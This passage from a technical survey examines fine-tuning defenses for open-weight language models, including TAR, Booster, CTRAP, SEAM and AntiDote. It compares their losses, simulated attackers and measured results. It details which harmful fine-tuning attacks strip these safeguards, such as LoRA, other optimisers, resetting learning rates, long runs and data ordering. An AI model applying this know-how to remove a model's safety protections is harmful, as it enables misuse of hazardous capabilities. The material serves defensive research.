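But the loss depends only on the comparison between two answers. Suppose that the reference model gives the refusal a log-probability of −10 and the harmful answer −60, and that the attacked model gives them −30 and −100. Then $\Delta$ is $-20 - (-40) = 20$, and with $\beta = 0.1$ the loss falls from 0.69 to 0.13. The defense has improved by this measure, yet the refusal is about 500 million times less likely than it was under the reference model. The attacked model will probably generate something else, which could be a harmful answer with different wording.

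DPO also doesn't require the attacker's training loss to stay high, as Tamirisa and colleagues acknowledge. The attack can make normal progress on its own data while the model still ranks the defender's pairs correctly. This could be one reason the TAR refusal model did much better under simulated attacks than under real ones. PATCHER instead trains the attacked model on safe responses, which makes those responses likely in absolute terms.

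### Booster: slowing the first step

Huang and colleagues designed Booster for fine-tuning services, where a company keeps the weights and fine-tunes the model on data that customers upload. A customer can hide harmful examples in that data, but is a much weaker attacker than someone who has downloaded the model, because the company chooses the optimiser, the learning rate and the number of epochs.

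Instead of making the harmful loss high, Booster tries to make it fall slowly. Let $L_h$ be the cross-entropy on harmful answers and $L_{\text{align}}$ the cross-entropy on refusals of harmful requests. The objective is:

$$\min_\theta \; L_{\text{align}}(\theta) + \lambda \big[ L_h(\theta) - L_h(\theta - \alpha u) \big], \qquad u = \frac{\nabla L_h(\theta)}{\|\nabla L_h(\theta)\|}$$

Dividing the gradient by its length gives the simulated step the fixed length $\alpha$. The bracketed term is the fall in harmful loss over that step. For a small $\alpha$, it is roughly $\alpha \|\nabla L_h(\theta)\|$, so Booster in effect penalises the steepness of the harmful loss at the released weights, as Zloczower and colleagues point out.

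Each update takes three passes through the model:

1. The defender computes the gradient of $L_{\text{align}}$ on a batch of refusals.
2. The defender computes the gradient of $L_h$ on a batch of harmful answers.
3. The defender temporarily moves the weights by $-\alpha u$ and computes the gradient of $L_h$ again, on the same harmful batch.

The original weights then change as follows:

$$\theta \leftarrow \theta - \eta \Big( \nabla L_{\text{align}}(\theta) + \lambda \big[ \nabla L_h(\theta) - \nabla L_h(\theta - \alpha u) \big] \Big)$$

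This update leaves out how $u$ depends on $\theta$, but this matters less than it does in TAR. The step has a fixed length, so changing $\theta$ can only change its direction. Because the step already points in the direction of steepest descent, a slight change in direction barely affects how far the loss falls, and the error is negligible for small $\alpha$.

Huang and colleagues tested Booster on Llama-2-7B. Their simulated customer uploaded 1,000 examples, mostly film reviews to classify as positive or negative, with some harmful examples from BeaverTails, a public collection of harmful requests and answers. The harmful score is the share of answers to 1,000 new harmful requests that a moderation model classified as unsafe:

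| Harmful share of the upload | 0% | 5% | 10% | 15% | 20% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary refusal training | 1.3% | 21.9% | 33.7% | 49.3% | 61.7% |
| Booster | 1.9% | 4.8% | 8.3% | 14.2% | 25.5% |

Accuracy on the reviews averaged 93.0% with Booster, slightly higher than the 90.4% without it. At a harmful share of 10%, Booster also lowered the score from 64.3% to 11.2% on Gemma-2-9B and from 25.5% to 1.6% on Qwen2-7B. Booster was less effective with larger uploads. With 2,500 examples, a tenth of them harmful, the score on Llama-2-7B was 50.9%, compared with 75.3% without Booster.

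Later tests with purely harmful data were much less favourable to Booster. *CTRAP* (Yi, Huang and colleagues, 2025) fine-tuned Gemma-2-9B on 100 to 500 harmful examples. The average harmful score was 39.4% after ordinary refusal training and 39.0% with Booster, though another table in the paper gives 37.2% for Booster. On Qwen2-7B, Booster's score was worse than that of ordinary refusal training, at 26.8% compared with 22.4%.

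Zloczower and colleagues tested Booster and five other defenses against a longer attack. They applied each defense to four chat models, then fine-tuned each defended model with LoRA on 9,000 harmful examples for 3,375 steps, at three learning rates. In all 72 runs, the defended model ended more harmful than it was at release. On Llama-3.1-8B at the highest learning rate, all six defended models finished within 0.013 of the undefended one on a harmfulness scale from 0 to 1. Each attack used a single random seed, but the pattern is too consistent to be due to chance.

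### CTRAP: training the model to break

Yi and colleagues argue that a capable model can always relearn harmful behaviour, so the defender should make it lose its capability instead. In their tests on Llama-2-7B, two defenses based on removing harmful knowledge initially raised the harmful loss, but it fell to the undefended model's level within about 400 steps.

Their method, CTRAP, simulates one harmful step and then trains the resulting model to answer ordinary conversations with a single fixed token $e$, such as "error":

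$$L_{\text{collapse}}(\theta') = \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)} \Big[ -\frac{1}{|y|} \sum_{t} \log p_{\theta'}(e \mid x, y_{<t}) \Big]$$

$$\min_\theta \; L_{\text{align}}(\theta) + \lambda\, L_{\text{collapse}}\big(\theta - \alpha \nabla L_h(\theta)\big)$$

Here $x$ is a user's message, $y$ is a normal reply and $|y|$ is the length of that reply in tokens. In CTRAP, $L_{\text{align}}$ covers normal replies as well as refusals. Its purpose is to rule out a model that always outputs "error", which would satisfy the collapse loss perfectly. The two terms use the same 5,000 ordinary conversations. The released model has to produce proper replies to them, and the model one harmful step away has to output "error", so the defender aims for a sharp change in behaviour after a small change to the released weights.

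CTRAP is designed to make an attacked model predict one meaningless token with certainty, while TAR's entropy loss is designed to make the model's predictions as uncertain as possible. CTRAP is also meant to damage ordinary conversation, whereas TAR applies its loss to forget-set text, so any such damage is a side effect.

In tests with purely harmful data, CTRAP did far better than Booster. Its average harmful score was 5.2% on Gemma-2-9B (compared with 39.4% after ordinary refusal training), 1.5% on Qwen2-7B (22.4%) and 10.4% on Llama-2-7B (34.2%). When asked for offensive words after an attack, a CTRAP model wrote "error" repeatedly. After harmless fine-tuning, CTRAP matched the ordinary model on school mathematics problems, with an average accuracy of 40.7%, and was within one percentage point of it on two classification tasks.

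By the formula above, the collapse loss should fall as harmful fine-tuning breaks the model down. Yi and colleagues report that it rises instead, and that it stays low during harmless fine-tuning, so they may have plotted a different quantity or reversed the sign.

The attacks in these tests used at most 500 harmful examples and a learning rate of $10^{-5}$. Zloczower and colleagues used 9,000 examples and, at the highest setting, a learning rate ten times as large. On Zephyr-7B, another open-weight chat model, their attack raised the harmfulness of the CTRAP model from 0.03 to 0.52. It also lowered the model's average score on four general tests from 0.574 to 0.501, so the attacker lost some capability but kept a working model.

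### SEAM: opposing gradients without an attack

Wang, Zhu and Wang (2025), in *Self-Destructive Language Models*, want harmful fine-tuning to destroy the model too, but SEAM, their defense, involves no simulated attack. Write $g_h$ for the gradient of the loss on harmful answers and $g_b$ for the gradient on ordinary ones. A small attack step with learning rate $\alpha$ changes the ordinary loss by about $-\alpha\, g_b \cdot g_h$. If the two gradients point in opposite directions, this change is positive, and every step toward harmful answers makes the model worse at everything else. SEAM therefore minimises the cosine similarity of the two gradients, along with two other terms:

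$$\min_\theta \; -\log L_h(\theta) + a\, L_{\text{refuse}}(\theta) + b\, \frac{g_h \cdot g_b}{\|g_h\|\,\|g_b\|}$$

The first term raises the harmful loss, so the attacker needs more steps and does more damage to the model. The logarithm keeps this term from overwhelming the others. The second term, $L_{\text{refuse}}$, is the cross-entropy on refusals. Without this term, the model's general ability fell close to random guessing before any attack. Without the cosine term, attacks left general ability mostly intact, so the cosine term makes the model self-destruct.

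The dot product $g_b \cdot g_h$ also appears when a defender simulates a single attack step, so SEAM and CTRAP are more similar than they look. SEAM's estimate of the gradient keeps both Hessian terms, including the one that a first-order approximation drops. But the cosine term controls the angle only at the weights where the defender measures it, so the objective doesn't keep the gradients opposed once an attacker has moved away from those weights.

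Wang and colleagues trained SEAM on seven categories of harmful content and attacked it with seven others. The table shows average harmfulness and average accuracy on four general tests, both in percent, for Llama-2-7B:

| Attacker's learning rate | Undefended: harmfulness | Undefended: accuracy | SEAM: harmfulness | SEAM: accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $2 \times 10^{-5}$ | 27.1 | 51.9 | 11.7 | 49.7 |
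| $5 \times 10^{-5}$ | 78.5 | 50.2 | 1.5 | 47.7 |
| $8 \times 10^{-5}$ | 79.2 | 49.1 | 0.0 | 37.3 |
| $1 \times 10^{-4}$ | 79.6 | 48.8 | 0.0 | 33.7 |
| $2 \times 10^{-4}$ | 77.5 | 48.9 | 0.0 | 26.6 |

At the higher learning rates, the model breaks down as intended. At $5 \times 10^{-5}$, it is almost harmless, yet its accuracy is only about three points below its pre-attack 50.9%, so general collapse can't explain all of the protection. Nor can it when the attacker mixes harmful examples into ordinary ones. When 20% of the examples were harmful, harmfulness was 9.5% with SEAM and 76.6% without it, and general accuracy did not fall.

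An attacker who knows about SEAM could look for updates that make the model harmful while preserving its ability. Wang and colleagues tried some such attacks, which failed, but they list stronger ones as future work.

### How much weight to give the loss

In TAR, a larger weight on the tamper-resistance loss, $\lambda_{\text{TR}}$, increases resistance but reduces general ability. When Tamirisa and colleagues raised $\lambda_{\text{TR}}$ from 1 to 4 in the biology model, the MMLU score fell by about 1.7 points for each point of resistance gained. Accuracy on WMDP before an attack fell only slightly, from 29.3% to 28.1%. They compared only these two weights, so the best compromise could lie between them or below 1.

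In Booster and CTRAP, too much weight makes the model less safe. The table shows the harmful score after an attack:

| Defense | Small weight | Best weight tested | Large weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Booster | 25.6% ($\lambda = 0.1$) | 5.2% ($\lambda = 20$) | 77.2% ($\lambda = 100$) |
| CTRAP | 6.0% ($\lambda = 0.01$) | 2.2% ($\lambda = 0.1$) | 12.2% ($\lambda = 1$) |

At $\lambda = 100$, Booster did more than twice as badly as ordinary refusal training, which scored 33.7% in the main test. Huang and colleagues suggest that the model can no longer optimise the safety loss properly. A more specific explanation is that a model that already gives harmful answers has little left to learn from harmful data, so its harmful loss barely falls during the simulated step and the penalty is close to zero. Only $L_{\text{align}}$ penalises the model for already being harmful, and its relative weight is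 small when $\lambda$ is large. Huang and colleagues' measurements are consistent with this explanation, since the Booster model began fine-tuning with a lower harmful loss than the ordinary model. TAR's losses don't have this weakness, because they penalise a model that is fully harmful after the attack.

The length of the simulated step needs similar care. Increasing Booster's $\alpha$ from 0.1 to 0.5 raised the harmful score from 8.3% to 72.4%.

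### Matching the loss to the goal

Entropy is the best-supported choice for removing dangerous knowledge. It needs only the forget-set text, it has a natural maximum, and it produced the strongest results on WMDP. Refusal losses suit this goal poorly because a model trained to refuse still contains the knowledge.

No loss has worked well for preserving refusal in open-weight models. Kuo, Smith and Yadav (2026), in *Open-Weight LLM Fine-Tuning Defenses Are Susceptible to Simple Attacks*, compared several defenses on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. After fine-tuning, the undefended model complied with 76.6% of harmful requests, SEAM with 73.4%, Booster with 71.8% and TAR, using DPO, with 50.4%. But TAR also weakened the model's general ability, with an MMLU score of 47.4%, compared with 63.0% for SEAM and 68.0% for the undefended model. SEAM defended the model far less well than in its original tests,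 perhaps partly because Kuo and colleagues trained it on different data.

Booster is a reasonable choice for the setting it was built for, where a company runs the fine-tuning itself and expects harmful examples to be a small part of each upload. Its results with purely harmful data give little reason to use it on open weights.

CTRAP and SEAM suit a developer who would rather have the model break than be misused, and who can accept that some legitimate users might break it by accident, such as a team training a content filter on abusive messages. In the one relevant test, Wang and colleagues fine-tuned a SEAM model on 2,000 harmless requests that sound sensitive, and its general accuracy rose slightly, from 50.8% to 52.4%. But the answers in that data were harmless too, so the test doesn't cover users who need to train on harmful text.

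## Choosing the simulated attackers

Any loss the defender chooses applies only to the attacked models that the simulation produces. The set of simulated attackers, $\mathcal{A}$, is therefore the defender's working definition of the threat. An attack outside this set fails only if the training generalises to it. Zloczower and colleagues surveyed fifteen defenses, including MLAC, TAR, Booster and CTRAP, and concluded that each relies on a limited model of the attacker.

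Besides the number of steps, the defender has to settle six things about each simulated attacker:

- The data can be the forget set, other text on the same subject, harmless text or a mixture.
- The order of the data matters in a mixture, because the harmful text can come first, last or throughout.
- The optimiser matters because two optimisers can take different paths from the same starting point.
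- The learning rate can be high or low, and it can stay constant, rise gradually at the start (a warm-up), or repeatedly fall and reset.
- The batch size sets how many examples each step averages over, which affects how noisy the steps are.
- The attacker can update all the weights or only LoRA matrices.

Even a small change in one of the attacker's settings can matter a lot. In *Defending Against Malicious Finetuning by Scaling Train-time Adversarial Attacks*, the PATCHER defence trains against a single simulated attacker, which uses AdamW at a learning rate of $10^{-5}$. When the real attacker used the same rate, the average attack success rate over three test sets was about 21%, compared with 51% for ordinary refusal training. Doubling the real attacker's learning rate raised these figures to 45% and 57%, so PATCHER lost more than half of its advantage. The paper suggests adding simulated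 attackers with other learning rates and optimisers.

The order of the data also changed the result. An attack with 1,600 steps of math word problems followed by 400 steps of harmful examples left the PATCHER model with an average ASR of 31%. Reversing the order gave 22%, probably because the harmless training at the end restored some refusals.

### The attackers in TAR

Tamirisa and colleagues wrote a short list of attackers for each TAR model. These are the lists for biology and refusal:

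| Attacker | Training data | Learning rate |
|---|---|---|
| Biology 1 | Forget-set passages from the Pile | $2 \times 10^{-5}$ |
| Biology 2 | Forget-set passages from the Pile | $4 \times 10^{-5}$ |
| Biology 3 | Camel biology passages | $2 \times 10^{-5}$ |
| Biology 4 | Camel biology passages | $4 \times 10^{-5}$ |
| Biology 5 | Retain set, then forget-set passages from the Pile | $2 \times 10^{-5}$ |
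| Biology 6 | Retain set, then forget-set passages from the Pile | $4 \times 10^{-5}$ |
| Refusal 1 | Worse answers from HH-RLHF | $2 \times 10^{-5}$ |
| Refusal 2 | Worse answers from HH-RLHF | $2 \times 10^{-6}$ |
| Refusal 3 | Worse answers from HH-RLHF | $4 \times 10^{-5}$ |

All nine simulated attackers update every weight, using AdamW for 64 steps with a batch size of 64 and no warm-up. The biology attackers differ mainly in their data, and their learning rates differ only by a factor of two. The refusal attackers share one dataset, but their learning rates span a factor of 20.

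The eight attacks that did best against the finished biology model all used something missing from its list of simulated attacks: another optimiser, a learning rate that resets, a much lower learning rate, or LoRA. Batch sizes of 32 and 128 were also missing, but this did no damage, as attacks that used them left the model at 30% or below on WMDP.

The success of the attacks with a low learning rate is surprising, because they could move the weights no further than the simulated attacks could. AdamW usually moves a weight by at most about the learning rate at each step, so 500 steps at $2 \times 10^{-6}$ can move it by about 0.001, while a simulated attack of 64 steps at $2 \times 10^{-5}$ can move it by about 0.0013. The defense probably depends on the size of the attacker's steps as well as the total distance. Near the defended weights, larger steps may overshoot while smaller ones reduce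 the attacker's loss.

The refusal list does include the low learning rate, but it's unclear from the experiments whether that helped, because the five real attacks on the refusal model used higher rates, between $10^{-5}$ and $4 \times 10^{-5}$.

For chemistry and cybersecurity, Tamirisa and colleagues replaced the second forget dataset with the retain set. Two of the six simulated attackers in each list therefore train only on harmless text, as an ordinary user might. Including them makes sense for security because harmless fine-tuning can also weaken a safeguard. But the defender's loss on these runs measures only whether the blocked knowledge stays blocked, so it doesn't reward the defender for making the harmless fine-tuning succeed.

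### Patching a known weakness

The biology list originally had no attackers that used the retain set. Early versions of TAR then failed against real attacks that mixed retain-set and forget-set training, so Tamirisa and colleagues added simulated attackers of this kind. They later trained the model with and without them to measure the effect. The table shows accuracy on the WMDP biology questions after an attack, in percent:

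| Simulated attackers | All 26 attacks | The two mixed attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Without mixed data | 44.9 | 58.7 |
| With mixed data | 35.2 | 29.7 |

The simulated and real versions of the attack use the data in opposite orders, even though the paper gives them the same label. In training, the attacker starts with the retain set and switches to the forget set at a random point, on average after two-thirds of the 64 steps. In the test, the attacker trains on the forget set for the first 200 steps and on the retain set for the remaining 300.

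A possible reason why training against one order protects against the other is that TAR measures its loss throughout the simulated attack, including the long first part on harmless text. The model would therefore be trained to keep ordinary fine-tuning from bringing the knowledge back, and the second part of the real attack relies on ordinary fine-tuning to do this.

The averages suggest that the patch did more than fix the attack that prompted it. Across all 26 attacks, accuracy fell by a total of about 252 percentage points ($26 \times 9.7$). The two mixed attacks account for 58 of those points, so accuracy on the other 24 fell by about eight points on average. The published comparison doesn't show which of those 24 attacks the patch weakened. It also doesn't include MMLU scores, so the patch may have reduced the model's general ability somewhat.

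Even with the patch, LoRA attacks restored most of the biology knowledge. Tamirisa and colleagues expect that future work could easily fix the remaining weaknesses in the same way. That is plausible for any one weakness, but they report only this patch and don't show what happens to older protections as more simulated attacks are added to training.

After developers patch a model by training against something similar to an attack that broke it, a good result on that attack is only weak evidence that the model will resist attacks they haven't seen. Some of the 26 test attacks were in the suite because they had broken earlier versions of TAR, so they had already influenced its design.

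### AntiDote: a learned attacker

A list can contain only attacks that the defender has thought of. Sanyal, Ray and Mandal (2026), in *AntiDote*, replace the list with a neural network that learns to attack. It is a hypernetwork, which means that its output is a set of weights for another network. For each layer that it attacks, it works as follows:

1. The defended model reads a harmful request, and the hypernetwork receives the resulting activations from that layer.
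2. A self-attention stage compares these activations with each other and picks out the ones that matter most for an attack.
3. The hypernetwork pools the results and passes them through a stack of further layers.
4. An output stage turns the result into two small matrices, $U_l$ and $V_l$.

Layers of different sizes have their own input and output stages but share everything in between. The product of the two matrices is a LoRA patch, which the hypernetwork adds to the layer's weight matrix $W_l$:

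$$W_l' = W_l + V_l U_l$$

The patch can change every entry of $W_l$, but not each one independently. If $W_l$ has 4,096 rows and columns and the patch has rank 16, the two small matrices have 131,072 entries in total, compared with 16.8 million in $W_l$. The patched model replaces the model that TAR would produce after 64 steps of fine-tuning.

The attacker and the defender train in turns. Let $\theta'$ be the patched weights, $y^+$ a refusal of request $x$ and $y^-$ a harmful answer. Both sides care about how strongly the patched model prefers the refusal:

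$$z = \log p_{\theta'}(y^+ \mid x) - \log p_{\theta'}(y^- \mid x)$$

During the attacker's turn, the defended model stays fixed and the hypernetwork learns to maximise $\log \sigma(-z)$, which makes the harmful answer more likely than the refusal. During the defender's turn, the hypernetwork stays fixed and the defender minimises:

$$-\log \sigma(z) + 0.8\, L_{\text{CE}} + 0.3\, L_{\text{KL}}$$

Here $L_{\text{CE}}$ is the cross-entropy on ordinary text, and $L_{\text{KL}}$ measures how far the model's predictions on that text have moved from the original model's. The defender computes both on the model without the patch, much as TAR applies its retain loss before the attack. The defender trains only rank-16 LoRA matrices, which saves memory.

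The attacker and defender have opposing goals, but the attacker's loss isn't the defender's with the sign reversed, and this probably helps keep the contest going. When the defender is well ahead, at $z = 5$, the attacker's gradient with respect to $z$ has a size of 0.993, which gives it a strong signal to learn from. If the attacker used the defender's loss with the sign reversed, the size would be only 0.007, and an attacker that fell behind would hardly be able to catch up.

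Sanyal and colleagues also argue that their method avoids the first-order approximation, because the defender can differentiate through a hypernetwork far more easily than through a fine-tuning run. But this gives the exact gradient for a generated patch, which may not resemble a real attack. In one way the simulated attacker is stronger than a real one, because the hypernetwork can make a different patch for each request, whereas a real attacker needs a single set of weights that works for all of them. It is also weaker, because it has only one pass to find the patch and can make only low-rank changes, while a real attacker can train all the weights for thousands of steps.

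Zloczower and colleagues classify AntiDote in two ways. In their table, they group it with defenses that protect the model against limited changes near the released weights. In their discussion, they group it with defenses that simulate a future attack. Both descriptions fit because AntiDote's hypernetwork learns which changes to make but never fine-tunes the model.

### How well AntiDote worked

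Sanyal and colleagues tested AntiDote on ten open-weight models with between 0.6 and 27 billion parameters. They fine-tuned each on data that was 20% harmful and 80% harmless, then measured the harmful score with a classifier. The baseline had standard fine-tuning instead of a special defense. All figures are percentages, and the last row averages the results for all ten models:

| Model | Baseline | TAR | Booster | AntiDote |
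|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5-0.6B | 31.5 | 24.1 | 8.1 | 5.1 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 38.1 | 28.5 | 8.8 | 5.9 |
| Aya Expanse 8B | 39.4 | 29.8 | 9.6 | 9.8 |
| Gemma-3-27B | 44.2 | 33.0 | 13.5 | 9.8 |
| Average of ten | 38.6 | 29.0 | 9.6 | 7.4 |

AntiDote did far better than TAR but only about two points better than Booster, which simulates a single step of gradient descent. The learned attacker may therefore explain little of the improvement over the baseline. Accuracy on the harmless tasks after fine-tuning averaged 92.7% with AntiDote and 91.6% with the baseline, so the defense didn't make the models harder to fine-tune for ordinary purposes.

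A second experiment fine-tuned models on four standard benchmarks. The average harmful score was 6.3% for AntiDote and 7.3% for Booster. But Booster scored lower after fine-tuning on school mathematics problems, at 6.5% compared with 8.8% for AntiDote.

The researchers ran 52 further attacks, including jailbreak prompts, manipulation of the model's activations and changes to its weights. AntiDote had low harmful scores on most of them. Booster and TAR did slightly better against requests framed as hypothetical and requests surrounded by distracting instructions. Sanyal and colleagues say this is because such prompts produce normal-looking activations, which fool the hypernetwork. That doesn't fit their description of the method, in which the hypernetwork generates attacks during training and isn't part of the defended model. More likely, the generated patches didn't prepare the model for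 such prompts.

The main uncertainty is how well AntiDote would withstand a determined attacker who updates all the weights. Sanyal and colleagues present full-parameter fine-tuning as the threat but train against low-rank patches. The PATCHER paper lists AntiDote among the defenses designed mainly for LoRA-style attacks but doesn't test it. Zloczower and colleagues didn't run their longer attacks on it either. All the results above come from AntiDote's developers, and their main test used mostly harmless data.

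### Fixed lists, random draws and learned attackers

With a fixed list of $n$ attackers, the defender can minimise either the average loss or the worst one:

$$\min_\theta \frac{1}{n} \sum_{i=1}^{n} L_{\text{TR}}(\text{attack}_i(\theta)) \qquad \text{or} \qquad \min_\theta \max_i L_{\text{TR}}(\text{attack}_i(\theta))$$

TAR minimises the average loss across the simulated attackers. Suppose an update lowers the loss against five attackers by 0.1 each and raises it against the sixth by 0.3. The average falls by about 0.03, so the defender accepts the update. If the sixth attacker was already the most successful, a defender who minimised the highest loss would reject it.

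Worst-case training takes more compute because the defender has to run every attack to find the worst one. For TAR's six biology attackers, this would mean 288,000 simulated steps instead of 48,000. It can also be less stable, since each update responds to a single attacker and may undo progress against the others. A compromise that needs less compute would be to run one attack per update but choose recently successful attackers more often. VAA, one of the defenses that Zloczower and colleagues tested, applies a similar idea to its training examples, putting more emphasis on groups on which the model does badly.

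If the defender simulates one attacker per update, adding attackers to the list leaves fewer updates for each, though an update takes no more compute. If TAR's six biology attackers are equally likely to be chosen, each is used in about 125 of its 750 updates. With 24 attackers, each would be used in about 31. A list also can't cover every combination of settings. The datasets, optimisers, learning rates, schedules, batch sizes and types of fine-tuning in TAR's 26 biology attacks could combine in 864 ways, more than the number of updates.

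Defenders can sample attack settings at random to cover the gaps between listed values. A broad range doesn't guarantee robustness, since SOPHON samples widely and a longer attack with Adam still defeated it. Some samples are probably wasted, because an attack fails by itself if its learning rate is far too high and barely changes the model if the rate is far too low. Sampling also doesn't cover options that the defender hasn't considered, such as LoRA.

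A learned attacker can find weaknesses that nobody listed, and it adapts as the defense improves. Generating a patch also takes fairly little compute, because it needs only a single pass through the hypernetwork. However, a failed attack is hard to interpret, since the defense may be strong or the hypernetwork may have trained badly. With simulated fine-tuning, the defender can run the same attack on an undefended model to check that it normally works. Training against a hypernetwork can also cycle, with the defender closing one weakness, the attacker moving to another, and the first one opening again. Sanyal and colleagues gave the defender a lower learning rate than the attacker, $3 \times 10^{-5}$ compared with $2 \times 10^{-4}$, to make training more stable.

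The comparison with TAR comes closest to testing a learned attacker against a fixed list, since both methods use a preference loss for refusals. But the methods also differ in their data, retain losses and which weights the defender trains, so the 22-point gap in average harmful scores can't be attributed to the choice of attacker alone.

MLAC suggests a compromise. Its attacker runs ordinary fine-tuning, which is known to work, but also improves during training. Calculating the gradients for this takes a lot of compute with a large language model, so a defender could instead try several learning rates, optimisers and LoRA settings every hundred updates or so, and train mainly against whichever attack currently does the most damage.

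## Setting the length of the simulated attack

After choosing the simulated attackers, the defender decides how many steps each attack should run. This number, the training horizon $K$, is usually far smaller than the number of steps in a real attack. Booster and CTRAP simulate a single step and TAR simulates 64, while someone who has downloaded the model can train it for thousands. These defenses are therefore useful only if resistance learned against $K$ steps carries over to much longer attacks.

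### Longer simulations gave longer plateaus

Tamirisa and colleagues trained versions of TAR with $K$ set to 8, 16, 32 and 64, then attacked each for 1,000 steps on held-out biology text. The attacker's loss stayed on a high plateau before dropping, and a larger $K$ made the plateau higher and longer. They conclude that a defender can increase resistance by using more computation, and they chose 64 steps as a compromise. MLAC had also shown that resistance grows with the number of simulated steps, but on a tiny model, where 16 steps were enough.

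If every version had the same number of outer updates, the $K = 64$ version went through eight times as many simulated steps as the $K = 8$ version, so longer attacks or more total training could explain the result. The comparison covers only the attacker's loss, and without an MMLU score for each version, we can't tell whether the higher plateaus came with more damage to general ability.

TAR's most impressive run was the 1,000-step attack mentioned earlier, which used a learning rate of $2 \times 10^{-5}$. The attacker's loss stopped falling after the first 200 steps and never went below 7, a level at which the model typically gives the correct next token a probability of about 1 in 1,100. LLMU, by contrast, failed in fewer than 20 steps.

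That attack was almost 16 times as long as the simulated ones. A safer estimate is about eight times, because the plateau was consistent between runs only for the first 500 steps.

### Why resistance might outlast the simulation

TAR's objective covers only the first 64 steps of an attack. The resistance continues past that point only if the weights the attacker reaches later behave like those the defender trained on.

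One possible reason is that the defender has made the attacker's loss flat, as Tamirisa and colleagues intended. On a flat stretch, the gradient is mostly noise from the particular batch. AdamW still takes sizeable steps, because it rescales small gradients, but the steps point in different directions and largely cancel out. If the directions were completely random, the distance from the start would grow with the square root of the number of steps. After 1,000 steps, the weights would be about 32 step lengths away, half as far as after 64 steps in a straight line. A long attack could therefore stay within the region that the simulated attacks had explored. If it reached a slope, the steps would line up and the loss would drop quickly. When that happened would depend on the order of the data.

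Rosati, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Limits of Convergence-Rate Control for Open-Weight Safety*, give reasons to doubt that flatness can protect a model for long. They start from a standard result for a smooth, bowl-shaped loss. The best method that uses only gradients is guaranteed to come within $\epsilon$ of the lowest loss after about this many steps:

$$k \approx \sqrt{\frac{2L\,\|\theta_0 - \theta_*\|^2}{\epsilon}}$$

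$\theta_*$ is the lowest point and $L$ is an upper limit on the curvature. Doubling the distance to $\theta_*$ doubles the number of steps, and so does quadrupling the curvature. A flatter surface takes fewer steps because the attacker can safely use a higher learning rate. A real loss isn't bowl-shaped, so the attacker can still reach a plateau, but the formula suggests trying larger steps there.

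Rosati and colleagues see more promise in sharp curvature, which forces the attacker to take tiny steps. But they also prove that an attacker can undo a broad class of such defenses by adding layers to the model, and that the resources needed grow only linearly with the model's size.

### Protection within a limited region

Zloczower and colleagues make a more general argument, which applies to all fifteen defenses in their survey. They reduce the training objectives to four templates. In each, $L_{\text{align}}$ is the ordinary loss that keeps the released model safe and useful, $L_c$ is the part of it that measures general ability, and $L_h$ is the loss on harmful answers:

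| What the defender minimises | Where the defender trains the protection | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| $\max_{\delta \in \Delta} L_{\text{align}}(\theta + \delta) + \lambda L_c(\theta)$ | Within a limited set $\Delta$ of changes to the weights or activations | Vaccine, VAA |
| $L_{\text{align}}(\theta) - \beta L_h(\theta) + \alpha R_{\text{purge}}(\theta)$ | In the activations that harmful text produces before release | RepNoise |
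| $L_{\text{align}}(\theta) + \lambda R(\theta')$, where $\theta'$ is the attacked model | Along a simulated attack | MLAC, TAR, Booster, CTRAP |
| $L_{\text{align}}(\theta) + L_{\text{couple}}(\theta)$ | In a link between harmful and ordinary behaviour | SEAM, SDD |

$R_{\text{purge}}$ removes useful information from the activations, $R$ penalises an attacked model that behaves as the attacker wants, and $L_{\text{couple}}$ makes the model's ordinary answers worse as it learns harmful ones. Nothing maintains these protections after release. Zloczower and colleagues argue that, with enough training, an attacker moves the weights to a place where the protection no longer applies. The defender can't solve this by training for longer, because the attacker chooses the length of the attack afterwards.

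The argument shows that these objectives guarantee nothing beyond a certain point, but we can't use it to predict where a defense will fail. TAR's plateau, for example, continued well past step 64. The argument is also weaker for the second template, because if a defense had removed the information, moving the weights wouldn't bring it back, and the attacker would have to supply it.

### Three epochs of harmful fine-tuning

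The long LoRA attacks by Zloczower and colleagues tested this prediction, and all 72 defended models ended more harmful than at release. The researchers kept the attack the same but let it continue for three epochs of the 9,000 harmful examples. The 72 runs covered every combination of six defenses (Vaccine, VAA, SAM-unlearning, Booster, CTRAP and SDD), four chat models (Llama-2-7B, Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen3-8B and Zephyr-7B) and three peak learning rates ($10^{-5}$, $3 \times 10^{-5}$ and $10^{-4}$). Another 12 runs attacked the undefended originals in the same way.

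Each run saved 21 checkpoints, spaced roughly logarithmically from step 1 to step 3,375. At each checkpoint, the model answered 1,000 new harmful requests, and StrongREJECT, an automated judge, scored the answers from 0 to 1 by how useful they were for the harmful purpose. The model also answered 600 questions from four tests of general ability.

The defended models' harmfulness rose by 0.372 on average, with individual rises ranging from 0.022 to 0.520. In most runs, it rose during the first epoch, over the same stretch of training as in the undefended model. At the highest learning rate, every Llama-3.1-8B model, defended or not, finished with a harmfulness between 0.515 and 0.528.

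Ending above the starting point is a low bar for calling an attack successful, however, and a rise of 0.022 would matter little. Changes in general ability also varied, as these four runs at the highest learning rate show:

| Defended model | Final harmfulness | General ability at release | General ability at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vaccine on Llama-2-7B | 0.393 | 0.451 | 0.537 |
| CTRAP on Zephyr-7B | 0.521 | 0.574 | 0.501 |
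| VAA on Qwen3-8B | 0.241 | 0.455 | 0.255 |
| VAA on Zephyr-7B | at most 0.069 | 0.425 | 0.378 |

The attack on the Vaccine model succeeded completely, making the model both more harmful and more capable. VAA on Qwen3-8B is a partial exception, because its harmfulness peaked at 0.363 and then fell, while its general ability dropped to about chance on four-option questions.

VAA on Zephyr-7B is the clearest exception. The model's harmfulness did not exceed 0.069 at any checkpoint or learning rate. But the defense had lowered general ability from 0.664 to 0.425 before the attack, so some of the apparent safety may come from the model being less capable. Zloczower and colleagues also note that VAA might fail under a longer attack than they tested.

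Of the six defenses, which did not include TAR or MLAC, only Booster and CTRAP train against a simulated attack. VAA also uses a harmful fine-tune, but only beforehand, to find which safety examples the model forgets most easily. For this family of defenses, the study therefore shows that protection learned from one simulated step rarely survives thousands of real ones. It doesn't vary $K$, so it can't show how much simulating 16 or 64 steps would help. It also tests refusal, whereas TAR's best results are on dangerous knowledge.

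The early checkpoints can't show how soon each defense failed, either. The learning rate started at zero and rose over the first 337 steps, so the first 70 steps were equivalent to only about seven at the full rate. An attacker who planned a 70-step run would raise the rate much sooner and get further in the same number of steps.

All the runs used the same dataset. The researchers also used the 600 general questions to choose settings for four of the defenses, so those scores are a less independent test.

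### How long TAR lasted in outside tests

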